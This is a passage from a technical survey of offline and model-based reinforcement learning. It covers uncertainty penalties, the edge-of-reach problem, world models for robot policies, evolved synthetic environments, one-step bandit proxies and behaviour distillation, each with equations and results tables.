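An agent trained with the penalty could still learn behaviour that was not in its recordings. Yu and colleagues took recordings of Ant running forwards and changed the reward to require running at an angle. MOPO achieved a return of 2,531, compared with 2,312 for the best recorded episode and 14 for MBPO. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) combines the same kind of penalty with PPO, another training algorithm, to train policies for real robots offline.

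Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, drew a hard boundary instead. They trained four networks and measured the largest disagreement between any two of their predictions:

disc(s, a) = max over i, j of ‖f_i(s, a) − f_j(s, a)‖

If this exceeds a threshold, the model sends the agent to an extra state called HALT, where it stays and receives a reward of −κ at every step. With κ = 1 and γ = 0.99, the discounted sum of these rewards is about −100. Under MOPO, a policy can briefly cross an uncertain region if the reward beyond it outweighs the penalty, whereas MOReL sends the agent to HALT.

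Kidambi and colleagues prove that a policy's return in this pessimistic model cannot be much higher than its real return, provided the model is accurate wherever the detector reports that it is. With unlimited data and perfect planning, the loss compared with the best policy is at most

[2R_max/(1−γ)] × E[γᵀ]

where R_max is the largest reward in absolute value and T is the step at which the best policy first enters unknown territory. With R_max = 1 and γ = 0.99, the limit is about 1.3 if T is 500, but 181 if T is 10, out of a possible range of 200. They also prove that, in the worst case, no offline algorithm can do substantially better.

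In the MOReL experiments, a version without the safeguard often improved for a few hundred updates and then got worse in the real environment, while MOReL improved almost steadily. MOReL's performance still depended heavily on the recorded data. On Ant, it reached a return of 3,663 with data from a partly trained policy but only 1,001 with data from a random one.

The practical detector assumes that the networks' predictions differ where they are wrong. But networks trained on the same recordings can make the same mistake, and the detector would then treat that region of the environment as known.

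### A penalty that worked for another reason

If model errors were the whole problem, these methods should do best with a perfect model. Sims, Lu and colleagues tested this in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) by replacing the learned model with the simulator's exact dynamics. They used MOBILE, a later penalty method, but the choice of penalty made no difference because every such penalty drops to zero when the model has no error. They ran the same test on their own method, RAVL.

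| Robot and recordings | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, exact dynamics | RAVL, exact dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, mixed | 71.7 | 72.2 | 77.3 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker2d, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 101.2 |

Sims and colleagues trace the collapse to the short rollouts. When a rollout stops after k steps, the algorithm uses its own estimate of the final state's value to account for later rewards. Some states are reachable only on the last step, so the agent never acts from them and the algorithm never corrects its estimates of their value. If one of these estimates is too high, training favours actions that lead to that state, and the error spreads to other estimates.

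Two findings support this explanation. First, the estimated values exploded during training. Model errors could have caused this only by producing rewards of around 100 million, but the rewards in the model stayed below 10 and were no larger than the true ones. Second, in a simple two-dimensional test, supplying the correct values for only these states, which made up 0.4 percent of those used in training, solved the problem completely.

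RAVL trains an ensemble of value estimators and uses the lowest estimate for the next state:

Q(s, a) ← r + γ × min over i of Q_i(s′, π(s′))

The estimators disagree most about states that training has never updated, so their minimum estimate is low there. Sims and colleagues argue that penalties for model uncertainty had worked largely by accident, because they are also highest far from the recordings. Models for these benchmark tasks are very accurate, so errors in the dynamics may matter more on other tasks. Still, the result means that every method with short rollouts also assumes that the value estimates are sound where the rollouts end.

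### Dreamer and Minecraft

The Dreamer agents follow Ha and Schmidhuber in training on compact codes instead of images. *WorldArena 2.0* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) credits these agents with reducing the amount of experience needed to learn in simulation.

Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap trained an agent, Dreamer 4, to obtain diamonds in Minecraft using only recordings. The task has nearly ten times as many steps as the longest possible episode in the Doom experiment. The agent had no access to the game during training, so it could not correct the model's errors by acting, as in the settings that MOPO and MOReL address. Its success shows that offline training in a world model can scale to long tasks in a complex game, although a game is easier to record and reset than a physical robot.

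### Robot policies trained in generated video

Robotics researchers now use large video generators that predict what the camera will see after each action. Jin and colleagues compared seven of these as training environments. All the policies started from π0.5, a 3.3-billion-parameter model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. The researchers first trained it to imitate 1,000 expert runs in the RoboTwin 2.0 simulator. The two tasks were pressing a bell and repositioning a bottle.

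The researchers adapted the world models to the RoboTwin simulator with 3,000 recorded runs and then kept the models fixed. In each world model, the policy made attempts in groups of four, and training reinforced those that scored above their group's average. The researchers then ran the final test of every policy in RoboTwin, which serves as the real environment in this part of the study.

A generated video does not contain the exact object positions that the simulator uses to check for success, so Jin and colleagues tried three substitute rewards. The first was a small network trained on the recorded runs to score images. The second was a general vision-language model, Qwen3.5-9B, which judged sequences of images without task-specific training. The third measured how closely a predicted image resembled a picture of the goal.

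Imitation alone had a success rate of 43.8% on the bell task and 55.1% on the bottle task. Reinforcement learning directly in the simulator had a success rate of 87.3% on the bell task and 78.9% on the bottle task.

| World model | Trained image scorer | Vision-language model | Similarity to goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSora | 56.3 / 60.2 | 55.3 / 57.0 | 53.1 / 58.0 |
| IRASim | 53.1 / 61.3 | 53.5 / 59.0 | 50.8 / 59.4 |
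| iVideoGPT | 52.5 / 56.3 | 48.4 / 58.6 | 52.2 / 60.9 |
| Cosmos-Predict-2.5 | 67.4 / 63.5 | 54.1 / 58.4 | 63.1 / 61.1 |
| RoboScape | 68.8 / 60.7 | 55.5 / 59.4 | 63.5 / 59.2 |
| Ctrl-World | 69.5 / 70.7 | 66.8 / 65.0 | 69.9 / 66.0 |
| WoVR | 75.0 / 67.2 | 69.4 / 64.5 | 72.1 / 61.4 |

All 42 combinations beat imitation alone. The best combination for each task achieved roughly 70 percent of the improvement from training in the simulator, falling short by 12 points on the bell task and 8 on the bottle task. These gaps can't be attributed entirely to the video models, because the policies trained in the simulator also had its exact reward.

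The smaller improvements are weak evidence. Jin and colleagues ran each combination once and reported the best score at any checkpoint, so even a policy that only fluctuated around its starting level would probably show a gain. This could explain an improvement of one or two points, but it is unlikely to explain the 31-point improvement.

WoVR led on the bell and Ctrl-World on the bottle under all three rewards, which suggests that their advantage does not depend on a particular scorer. The choice of reward made a large difference for some other models. Cosmos-Predict-2.5 and RoboScape each lost about 13 points on the bell when the vision-language model replaced the trained scorer.

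The realism of a model's video was a poor guide to the model's usefulness. In a separate comparison, the commercial generators Veo 3.1 and Wan 2.6 produced the best-looking video, but Ctrl-World and IRASim scored more than three times as high on the accuracy of predicted motion. This accuracy matters because a robot policy depends on where the gripper and the object end up, which an attractive video can get wrong.

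Jin and colleagues also tested three policies on a physical two-armed robot that had to lift a bottle. The policy trained only by imitation made 10 percent progress, compared with 25 percent for the one trained in WoVR and 30 percent for the one trained in Ctrl-World. These figures measure progress through reaching, grasping and lifting, not success rates. The results suggest that some of the learning transferred to the physical robot, but ten attempts per policy are too few to show which world model is better.

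## Synthetic environments evolved to teach an agent

Jin and colleagues found in robot experiments that a world model's visual realism poorly predicted its usefulness for training. Ferreira and colleagues judged each synthetic environment only by how well agents trained on it scored on the real task, and did not aim for realism. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) treats trainable environments that adapt along with the agent as a separate category.

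### The two-level objective

Let ψ stand for the weights of the synthetic environment's network, and J_ψ(π) for the return of a policy π in that environment. The goal has two levels:

π_ψ = the policy π with the highest J_ψ(π)

ψ* = the weights ψ with the highest J_real(π_ψ)

The inner loop approximates the first line by training an agent on the synthetic environment. The outer loop approximates the second by changing ψ based on that agent's score on the real task.

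A perfect copy of the real environment would satisfy this objective, because its best policy is also the best policy for the real task. So would any other environment with the same best policy, even if its states and rewards differ greatly from the real ones. This objective is therefore weaker than value equivalence, which requires correct values as well as correct behaviour.

The outer loop also selects against environments that agents can exploit. If an agent learns a trick that works only in the synthetic environment, it scores poorly on the real task, and the search moves away from that environment.

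In practice, though, no agent finds the exact best policy. The inner loop trains an agent for a limited time, with a particular algorithm and settings, and the outer loop uses only that agent's score. An environment can therefore come to suit one algorithm and work badly for others.

### One round of the search

The synthetic environment is a small neural network that takes a state and an action and produces the next state and a reward. It has one hidden layer, with 83 units for CartPole and 167 for Acrobot, the two tasks in the main experiments. Each round of the search has four steps.

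1. Make 16 copies of the current weights and add different random noise to each, so that copy i has the weights ψᵢ = ψ + εᵢ. The noise follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.
2. Train a new agent, with random initial weights, on each of the 16 environments, for at most 1,000 episodes.
3. Freeze each agent's policy and run it for 10 episodes in the real environment. Its average return is the score Fᵢ.
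4. Update the weights: ψ ← ψ + α × (1/16σ) × Σ Fᵢεᵢ, where α sets the size of the step.

Ferreira and colleagues ran 200 rounds, though about 50 were often enough. Each round has to start with new agents, because an agent that kept its skills from the previous round might score well on the real task whatever the current environment was like.

### Natural evolution strategies

The update in the fourth step comes from a family of methods called natural evolution strategies, which need only the final scores. An ordinary gradient method would have to calculate how a small change in ψ alters every learning update the agent makes, and how those changes affect its real score. This calculation can be unstable and take a lot of computation, and it differs from one learning algorithm to the next.

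It estimates which direction would raise the average score of the noisy copies, using the identity

∇ E[F(ψ + ε)] = (1/σ²) × E[F(ψ + ε) × ε]

Here ∇ means the gradient with respect to ψ, and E is the average over the noise. The right-hand side contains no derivative of F, so the search can estimate it by trying some noise and recording the scores. (The fourth step divides by σ instead of σ², which only changes the scale of α.)

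Suppose the network had a single weight, currently 3.0. The search tries 3.1 and 2.9, and the resulting agents score 60 and 20. Multiplying each score by its noise gives 60 × 0.1 = 6 and 20 × (−0.1) = −2. The average is positive, so the update raises the weight. If both agents had scored 40, the products would cancel and the weight would stay at 3.0.

In practice, a synthetic environment has hundreds of weights, and each copy changes all of them at once. One score doesn't show which changes helped, so an estimate from 16 copies is very noisy. The useless changes average out only over many copies or many rounds, so these methods need a lot of parallel computation.

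Two refinements reduce the noise. Mirrored sampling tries each change in both directions, as in the example with one weight. The second refinement replaces each copy's raw score with a weight proportional to its improvement over the current ψ, or zero if it does no better. If ψ scores 40 and three copies score 30, 60 and 90, their weights are 0, 2/7 and 5/7. An automated search over settings picked both refinements for both tasks, and also chose σ, α and many of the agent's settings. This search formed a third loop around the other two and needed further real test episodes.

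### When to stop training an agent

Rewards in a synthetic environment have no fixed scale, so a return of 50 does not reveal whether the agent has learned the real task. Ferreira and colleagues therefore stop training once the return levels off:

|C₁₀ − C₂₀| / |C₂₀| ≤ 0.01

C₁₀ and C₂₀ are the average returns over the last 10 and the last 20 training episodes. If they are 50.2 and 50.0, they differ by 0.4 percent and training stops.

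An agent's return can level off before the agent has learned anything useful. The outer loop scores agents as they are when the rule stops them, so an environment that causes such an early plateau gets a low score. The search therefore favours environments on which agents have learned the task by the time their returns level off. This may be one reason why training on the finished environments is short, even though the search never rewarded speed directly. Ferreira and colleagues suggest that efficient synthetic dynamics are the likely reason.

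### CartPole and Acrobot

In CartPole, the pole-balancing task, the agent pushes the cart left or right and earns 1 per step for up to 200 steps. The task counts as solved at an average of 195. In Acrobot, the agent has to swing the tip of a hanging two-link arm above a line. It loses 1 per step for up to 500 steps, and the task counts as solved at an average of −100.

The inner loop used DDQN, an algorithm that estimates the return of each available action and normally picks the action with the highest estimate. Ferreira and colleagues produced 40 synthetic environments for CartPole, trained 10 new DDQN agents on each, and tested every agent for 10 real episodes, giving 4,000 results. Agents trained on the synthetic environments needed an average of 6,818 training steps, none of them in the real environment, which was about 60 percent fewer than the 16,887 needed by agents trained on the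 real CartPole.

The agents averaged 190.7 on the real task, slightly below the 195 threshold. Their settings were drawn at random, so this average includes some unfavourable combinations.

The two step counts depend on different stopping rules. Agents on the real task trained until their last 10 test episodes averaged above the threshold, and those that never reached it trained for the full 1,000 episodes. Agents on the synthetic environments stopped when their returns levelled off, so the comparison doesn't show how well an agent trained on the real task would have scored after 6,818 steps. Still, 190.7 out of 200 is a strong result for agents that had never trained on the real task.

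The result depended on varying the agents' settings during the search. In one version, Ferreira and colleagues drew new settings before training each agent: a learning rate between about 0.0003 and 0.003, a batch size and a layer width each between 42 and 384, and one to three hidden layers. In the other version, they kept one tuned combination throughout. They then tested both sets of environments on agents with randomly drawn settings. Agents trained in the second version's environments did clearly worse than those trained in the first version's or on the real task. They attribute this to overfitting, meaning that the environments had adapted to one particular agent. The test settings came from the same ranges as in the first version, so the experiment does not show whether the environments work outside these ranges.

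Long searches can overfit as well. Ferreira and colleagues think they saw this late in the Acrobot runs, and they suggest stopping early.

### Transfer to other algorithms

A synthetic environment is much more useful if it also works for algorithms that weren't used in the search. Ferreira and colleagues tested two such algorithms, Dueling DDQN and TD3. Dueling DDQN is similar to DDQN, but its network estimates separately how good a state is and how much better each action is than the others. TD3 is less similar because it uses one network to choose actions and others to estimate their value. It normally handles continuous actions such as motor forces, so the researchers adapted it to choose between discrete ones.

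| Task and algorithm | Training steps, synthetic | Training steps, real | Real score after synthetic training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, DDQN | 6,818 | 16,887 | 190.7 |
| CartPole, Dueling DDQN | 6,781 | 12,745 | Higher than after real training |
| CartPole, TD3 (five best environments) | 6,287 | 17,874 | 187 |
| Acrobot, Dueling DDQN | 18,376 | 29,531 | −111 |
| Acrobot, TD3 (five best environments) | 14,408 | 80,837 | −343 |

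Transfer to Dueling DDQN worked on both tasks. The Acrobot average of −111 is below the −100 threshold but substantially better than the average for agents trained on the real Acrobot with similarly varied settings.

Transfer to TD3 was weak, and many TD3 agents trained on the 40 CartPole environments did badly on the real task. Some of the environments worked consistently, so Ferreira and colleagues selected the five best. TD3 agents trained on these five averaged 187, compared with 152 for those trained on the real task. On Acrobot, many runs failed even though training was fast.

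Ferreira and colleagues chose the five environments by training 1,000 agents on each of the 40 environments and running each agent for 10 episodes on the real task. With 10,000 episodes per environment, luck probably had little effect on the ranking, so the optimizer's curse is a minor concern. The result shows that a few environments evolved with DDQN also suit TD3, but it doesn't help a designer who has a single environment evolved with DDQN and can't run the tests needed to find out whether it is one of those few.

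Researchers have described these results differently. Ferreira and colleagues write in their abstract that the proxies can transfer to unseen agents. In an earlier workshop version, *Learning Synthetic Environments for Reinforcement Learning with Evolution Strategies*, Ferreira, Nierhoff and Hutter (2021) wrote that transfer worked "very well" for Dueling DDQN and "in limited ways" for TD3. Liesen, Lu and colleagues (2024) write in the abstract of *Discovering Minimal Reinforcement Learning Environments* that the earlier environments "did not transfer to unseen RL algorithms", but later in the paper they describe the transfer as limited.

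"Limited" describes the transfer to other algorithms more accurately than either abstract does. The Dueling DDQN result shows that some transfer is possible, but Dueling DDQN is so similar to DDQN that this is weak evidence about other algorithms. TD3 was a harder test, and the typical environment failed it.

The workshop paper suggested varying the type of agent during the search, not just its settings, and Liesen and colleagues later did this in their own method. They also re-ran the original design with their own software, using populations of 64 to 256 (originally 16) and 64 real test runs per agent (originally 10). Their newer designs consistently beat the original. On MountainCar, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, agents trained on the original kind of environment never reached the goal. MountainCar gives no sign of progress until the car reaches the goal,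 and standard algorithms often fail on the real version too, so this failure is better evidence about the range of tasks the method can handle than about transfer between algorithms.

### States and rewards unlike the real ones

Ferreira and colleagues picked one synthetic environment at random for each task and trained 10 DDQN agents on it. They recorded every next state and reward during training and during 10 test episodes per agent in the real environment, then compared histograms of the two sets.

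The distributions differed clearly on both tasks. Some state variables covered a narrower range in the synthetic environment than in the real one, and others covered a wider range. For example, large cart velocities were rare in the synthetic environment, while the pole angle could exceed the real limit of 0.418 radians from vertical. The synthetic rewards were also more spread out than the real ones. In the real tests, the agents therefore met states and rewards that they had rarely seen in training, yet they averaged 199.3 on CartPole and −91.6 on Acrobot, above the threshold on both tasks.

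The agents could have caused the difference by behaving differently in training and in testing. Ferreira and colleagues checked this by feeding the states and actions from the real tests into the synthetic environment. The next states and rewards it produced looked more like those from training than like the real ones, so the synthetic environment is the more likely cause.

They suggest that the synthetic environments steer agents towards the states that matter and give them more informative rewards. In the real CartPole, every step gives a reward of 1 until the pole falls, so the reward is the same whether the pole is steady or about to drop. A synthetic reward that varies with the state can distinguish the two immediately. The states need not be realistic, as long as the right action is the same. A policy that pushes the cart towards the side where the pole leans could work even if every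 angle in training were twice the real one.

The histograms are consistent with this explanation but do not test it. Each shows only one variable, so they do not show how the reward depends on the state and action together, which is what the agent learns from. Ferreira and colleagues tested learned rewards with the real dynamics in their separate work on reward networks. They report no test of synthetic dynamics with the real reward. Such a test could have shown how much the altered states contribute on their own.

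### An accurate model that trained agents badly

Ferreira and colleagues also compared their CartPole environments with models of the same size trained by ordinary supervised learning. They recorded all the real test episodes from five evolutionary searches, each with 16 agents per round, 10 episodes per agent and 25 to 50 rounds. Each search therefore produced roughly 4,000 to 8,000 episodes, the same amount of real data that evolving a synthetic environment would use. They trained one model on each search's data to predict the next state and reward from the current state and action.

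The average squared error was 5 × 10⁻⁷, or a typical error of about 0.0007 in each predicted number. Ferreira and colleagues then trained agents on these models in the same way as on the synthetic environments, and collected the same number of test results on the real task. These agents averaged 15.01, compared with 190.7 for agents trained on synthetic environments. They had learned nothing useful, since pushing the cart at random usually keeps the pole up for about 20 steps.

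For two of the five models, most of the data came from episodes with scores of at least 190. Agents trained on only these two models did barely better, with an average of 17.73.

The low error applies only to data like the recordings, which all came from agents that had finished training and were no longer exploring. Successful episodes also dominate such data, because one 200-step success contributes as many transitions as twenty 10-step failures. A new agent begins by acting almost at random and soon tips the pole over, which takes it to states where the model had few examples. The same gap, between average error on recordings and error under a new policy, weakens the simulation lemma in practice. The test with the two best models does not rule out this problem, because their data was probably even narrower. Recordings of random play would have been a better test.

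Ferreira and colleagues list other possible causes: overfitting, sensitivity to the order of the training data, and predictions that are too smooth or too noisy. They did not investigate which of these was responsible.

The way episodes end may also have played a part. In CartPole, the only penalty for dropping the pole is that the episode ends and the rewards stop. Liesen and colleagues say the original synthetic environments also produce a signal that ends the episode, but Ferreira and colleagues describe the data for the supervised models as consisting only of states, actions and rewards. If a model predicted a reward of 1 at every step and never ended an episode early, every policy would earn the same return in it. The stopping rule would then end training almost immediately, because the average return would never change. This is conjecture, but it would explain how a model with almost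 no prediction error could be useless for training.

Predictive models can work on CartPole, despite the result of this comparison. Lambert and colleagues' controller earned 176 on their version of the task when it planned with a fitted model. Ferreira's later work, *Meta-Learning and Synthetic Data for Automated Pretraining and Finetuning* (2025), presents the One-Shot World Model, a network trained to predict the behaviour of randomly generated, untrained networks. At test time, it receives a sample of transitions from a real task and predicts what happens next. Agents trained on its predictions averaged 191.7 on CartPole, about the same as with evolved environments, and the method needs no separate search for each task. It did not solve MountainCar or Pendulum, another control task.

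The One-Shot World Model gives another hint that prediction error is a poor guide. When Ferreira and colleagues chose the sample of transitions that gave the lowest prediction error, the CartPole score fell from 191.7 to 108.0. But that version also used different pretraining data, so the choice of sample may not have caused the drop.

### What the search costs

Each round of the search uses at least 160 test episodes on the real task, so 50 rounds use at least 8,000. If a CartPole episode lasts 100 steps on average, that is 800,000 real steps, enough to train about 47 DDQN agents on the real task. The automated search for good settings adds to this total.

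The search trains at least 800 agents, some of which already solve the task, so someone who wants one good CartPole policy could keep the best of them. The finished environment is more useful to researchers who want to compare many learning algorithms or network designs on the same task.

The full 200 rounds took 5 to 6 hours for CartPole and 6 to 7 hours for Acrobot on 16 processor cores. Both tasks are very simple, with states of four and six numbers, and Ferreira says the method takes a lot of computation even in such a controlled setting. The best search settings for one task usually did not carry over to another, so each new task is likely to need its own tuning.

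In preliminary experiments on two harder tasks, the running robot HalfCheetah and the two-legged Humanoid, Ferreira and colleagues could not evolve environments that trained successful agents. They attribute this to their small number of parallel workers, and cite earlier research that used 80 workers with 18 cores each to solve Humanoid. That research evolved a policy directly, without training a new agent to score each candidate, so evolving an environment could well need even more computation. The preliminary experiments do not show whether more workers would have been enough. Liesen and colleagues later succeeded on HalfCheetah, but they changed the form of the synthetic environment as well as the scale of the search. They acknowledge that the search still takes far more computation than training agents on the real task.

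## Replacing a long task with one-step problems

In Ferreira and colleagues' synthetic environments, each episode began in a starting state from the real task. Liesen and colleagues included the starting states in the search by adding a small network that turns random numbers into a state. In most of the resulting environments, more than 80 percent of episodes ended after a single step.

Liesen and colleagues then capped every episode at one step. This leaves a contextual bandit, in which the agent sees one state, picks one action and receives one reward. The cap barely reduced performance on simple control tasks, except on Pendulum, where some searches ended with worse results, although the best results were about as good as before.

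The cap also made the search easier. A network that outputs only a reward needs far fewer weights than one that outputs the next state. It also never takes its own output as input. In longer synthetic episodes, that feedback had made state values grow until they overflowed. Learned starting states made the search work on MountainCar too, probably because agents could start in the states that matter instead of having to reach them.

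### Why one step can be enough

Liesen and colleagues prove that for any Markov decision process (MDP) there is a contextual bandit whose optimal policies are all optimal in the MDP too. The proof uses Q*(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. An optimal policy in the MDP picks the action with the highest Q*. In a bandit, nothing follows the first reward, so an optimal policy picks the action with the highest immediate reward. The proof therefore sets

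R_bandit(s, a) = Q*(s, a)

which makes the best action the same in both. The bandit's starting states are the states that an optimal policy visits in the MDP.

Consider three squares in a row, with the agent starting on square 1. Moving right from square 3 ends the episode with a reward of 10, and every other move earns 0. Moving left from square 1 leaves the agent where it is. With γ = 0.9, the values of Q* are:

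| Square | Move left | Move right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.29 | 8.1 |
| 2 | 7.29 | 9 |
| 3 | 8.1 | 10 |

On the real squares, both moves from square 1 earn nothing, so the agent has to work backwards from the final reward to learn which is better. In the bandit, it starts on any of the three squares, makes one move, receives the number in the table for that move and stops. It learns to move right everywhere, which is also the best policy on the real squares.

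The proof shows that a suitable bandit exists for the outer loop to find. It doesn't give a practical way to construct one, because calculating Q* requires solving the task first. Other rewards would also work if they are highest for the best action, such as 1 for that action and 0 for the rest.

### When two actions tie

The proof has a gap when two actions are equally good. Suppose the agent starts on square 2 and can also earn 10 by moving left from square 1. Both moves from square 2 now have a Q* of 9. If the optimal policy used to build the bandit always moves right, it visits only squares 2 and 3, so no bandit episode starts on square 1.

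A policy that moves left on square 2 and right on squares 1 and 3 earns the highest possible reward in the bandit. On the real task, it moves back and forth between squares 1 and 2 forever, so its return is 0 instead of 9.

The proof assumes that an optimal bandit policy picks the best action in every state it visits in the MDP. But the bandit's rewards constrain the policy only in states where bandit episodes start. This is enough when no actions tie for best, because the policy then has to copy the original one and so visits only the same states.

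One way to fix the proof is to make every state a possible starting state, which works at least when the number of states is finite. With continuous states, the policy could still be wrong at isolated points. If some episodes start on square 1, an optimal bandit policy has to move left there, because that earns 10 instead of 8.1, and it then finishes the real task. This fix also requires a discount factor γ below 1, which Liesen and colleagues assume. At γ = 1, every move in this example has a Q* of 10, so going back and forth looks as good as finishing. Another fix is to keep the original starting states but reward only the action that the original policy takes, which removes the tie.

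Wide coverage of the state space also seems to help agents learn. The starting states evolved for Pendulum covered much more of it than an expert visits. When Liesen and colleagues replaced them with the expert's states, agents no longer learned well within 10,000 steps. Replacing the evolved reward with the expert's Q-values, as in the proof, also worked badly. They suggest this may be because similar actions have nearly equal Q-values, so the agent can hardly tell them apart.

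### Results on simulated robots

Liesen and colleagues evolved bandits for robots in the physics simulator Brax. Agents trained in a bandit for 10,000 steps, while agents trained directly on the real task had about 5 million steps and tuned settings. The table gives the return on the real task after direct training, then after bandit training. DDPG is the algorithm that TD3 improves on.

| Robot | PPO | SAC | DDPG | TD3 |
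|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,522 / 854 | 3,119 / 2,739 | 1,536 / 3,012 | 3,326 / 2,985 |
| Walker2d | 2,040 / 858 | 4,140 / 1,323 | 698 / 1,304 | 4,606 / 1,322 |
| Swimmer | 84 / 349 | 125 / 362 | 349 / 365 | 232 / 365 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,487 / 1,657 | 7,736 / 5,810 | 3,263 / 6,162 | 13,214 / 6,556 |
| HumanoidStandup | 17,244 / 13,356 | 23,808 / 21,105 | 24,945 / 21,039 | 28,376 / 20,372 |

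Bandit training did better than direct training in 7 of the 20 comparisons. Liesen and colleagues call the results competitive, which is fair for Hopper and Swimmer. But the best bandit-trained agent got half the return of the best directly trained one on HalfCheetah, and less than a third on Walker2d. The gain in speed is clearer, since direct training took roughly 100 times as many steps to reach the same return.

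The Brax search used all four algorithms, so the table doesn't measure transfer to unseen algorithms. Liesen and colleagues tested that on the simpler control tasks. Bandits evolved with several algorithms and randomly drawn settings also trained agents with a different network shape or activation function. They worked for an evolution strategy too, but this was the only new learning algorithm tested.

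A better reason to expect transfer is that the bandit's optimal policy scored well on the real tasks, so any algorithm that finds this policy should succeed. Some settings also stop mattering, such as the discount factor, which has no effect when there is only one reward. PPO even learned MountainCar consistently from the bandit, although it usually fails to learn it from the real version.

For most of the Brax robots, the search ran for 2,000 rounds with 256 candidates each, so it trained 512,000 agents. Even one full-length test of each agent on the real task would take about 280 million steps, over 50 times as many as direct training used. A Brax search took up to 24 hours on a machine with four GPUs.

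A finished bandit can speed up other searches. Liesen and colleagues used the Pendulum bandit to evolve a new learning rule, a process that requires training agents over and over. The search needed about a hundredth of the usual steps, and the resulting rule matched PPO on Hopper, a task it had not been evolved for.

### Robots that only kept their balance

When Liesen and colleagues scored agents over the full 1,000 steps of a Brax episode, the search soon settled on bandits that trained robots to balance without moving forward.

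An example suggests why. Suppose a robot earns 1 per step for staying upright and 2 more per step for moving forward, and the episode ends if it falls. Standing still for 1,000 steps earns 1,000. A robot that has begun to run but falls after 80 steps earns only 240, so the search moves away from the bandit that trained the running robot. If the test lasts only 100 steps, standing still earns 100, while the running robot still earns 240.

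Liesen and colleagues used a curriculum to fix the problem. Tests lasted 100 steps for the first 200 rounds, then lengthened steadily to 1,000 steps over the next 1,600 rounds. The exact schedule made little difference, but searches without a curriculum got stuck.

Standing still did earn the return that the outer loop measured on the real task, so training on the bandits had not given the agents a false picture of that task. Scoring a proxy by real return therefore doesn't guarantee good behaviour, since the search can stop at a mediocre solution. The remedy depends on the task. On MountainCar, shortening the tests during the search from 1,000 steps to 200 helped.

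### Evolving the answers directly

An agent in a bandit still has to try actions to find out which earns the most reward. *Behaviour Distillation* (Lupu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) also removes this trial and error. Its outer loop evolves a small dataset of states, each paired with an action. The inner loop trains a new network to imitate these pairs, without any rewards, and the network's return on the real task is the dataset's score.

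Two pairs were enough for CartPole, one for pushing left when the pole leans left and one for pushing right when it leans right. Four pairs could train a competent Hopper policy. The main experiments used 64 pairs for Brax robots and 16 for MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. On all eight Brax tasks, evolving a dataset did at least as well as evolving a network's weights directly, although PPO generally outperformed both.

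The best results came from datasets evolved for one fixed set of initial network weights. Datasets evolved with varying initial weights scored lower but worked much better for new networks. Lupu and colleagues showed this on Hopper with seven network widths and 50 combinations of settings for each, but they left out the worse half of the runs at each width, so the comparison doesn't show how often training fails.

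Very small datasets limited what the policy could do. With four pairs, the Humanoid robot scored 1,013, close to the 1,000 or so it gets for standing still. On HumanoidStandup, the search found a glitch in the simulator's collision physics that produced an extremely high return by throwing the robot into the air. The simulator was the real environment here, so the outer loop, which rewards real return, also rewarded policies for exploiting the simulator's flaws.

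These datasets may be similar to bandits. In Liesen and colleagues' Pendulum test, agents that imitated an expert's actions in the evolved starting states did about as well as agents that learned from the evolved rewards.

Wilhelm and Ventura (2025), in *Distilling Reinforcement Learning into Single-Batch Datasets*, replaced evolution with gradients, which they could calculate because their agents learn in a single update. Agents trained on ten examples averaged 8,042 on the Atari game Centipede, compared with 8,011 for agents trained with PPO on the game itself. Making the dataset took 8 hours 17 minutes, while direct training took 54 minutes. Each agent then took 0.18 seconds to train on the dataset, so this method takes less total time than direct training for ten or more agents.

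They lacked the resources to finish the same process for three other Atari games. In simulated robot tasks, their agents beat PPO on Hopper (2,168 to 1,441) but earned only 332 on Walker2d, where PPO earned 3,537.

### A stored solution instead of a world

Lupu and colleagues describe their dataset as a summary of an expert policy, not of the environment. The bandits also leave out much of the task. In the CartPole bandit, the reward hardly changes with the cart's position or the pole's angle, presumably because an agent can do well using the velocities.

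A bandit evolved as a proxy for a task is of little use if the goal changes. One evolved for running forward contains only rewards for that goal and doesn't model how the robot moves, so it can't be used to work out rewards for a different goal. Yu and colleagues could retrain the Ant robot to run at an angle because their world model predicted the robot's movement.

The proxy also does little to determine how an agent behaves in states the proxy leaves out. The agent's network has to extrapolate to those states, and the result can depend on details unrelated to the task. Wilhelm and Ventura trained agents on the same CartPole dataset but changed the scale of the networks' initial random weights. The average score fell from 500 to 238, and from 365 to 16 in a version where the cart moves in two dimensions. Training with a single update is an extreme case because it leaves much of the initial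 network in place.

Lei, Cheng and Tao (2025), in *State Diversity Matters in Offline Behavior Distillation*, analysed how much these omitted states can cost. Let ε measure how far a policy's actions differ from an expert's in states the expert visits. Let ε_μ be the chance that a policy which has strayed outside those states is still outside them one step later. Over T steps with rewards of at most r_max, the loss of return is at most

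(ε_μT + 3) × εT × r_max

With T = 1,000, r_max = 1 and ε = 0.001, the limit is 503 if ε_μ is 0.5 but only 13 if ε_μ is 0.01. The same small error can therefore do far less harm if the policy is able to return to the expert's states. The proof assumes, roughly, that the policy visits those states no more often than the expert does.

Their experiments support the point about coverage. They compressed recordings of simulated robots into 256 state-action pairs. On Walker2d, policies trained on full recordings with many expert runs scored higher (107.2) than policies trained on more varied recordings of weaker play (84.6). After compression, the more varied recordings produced the higher score, 55.0 compared with 42.1. Giving rare states more weight during compression raised the average score across six sets of recordings from 35.3 to 38.8.

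A test that begins from the usual starting states may never reach the states omitted from training, so a high return on the real task is little evidence of how the agent behaves in them. If a push or a changed task puts the agent in one of these states, it may fail, or it may competently pursue the wrong goal (goal misgeneralisation).

### Training on random decision processes

Some researchers use randomly generated training tasks as proxies, so the proxies contain no solution to the target task. No single answer suits all of these tasks, so the network has to learn to work out a new task from examples. At test time its weights stay fixed, and it adapts by reading a record of recent states, actions and, in some versions, rewards. The One-Shot World Model applies the same idea to predicting an environment.

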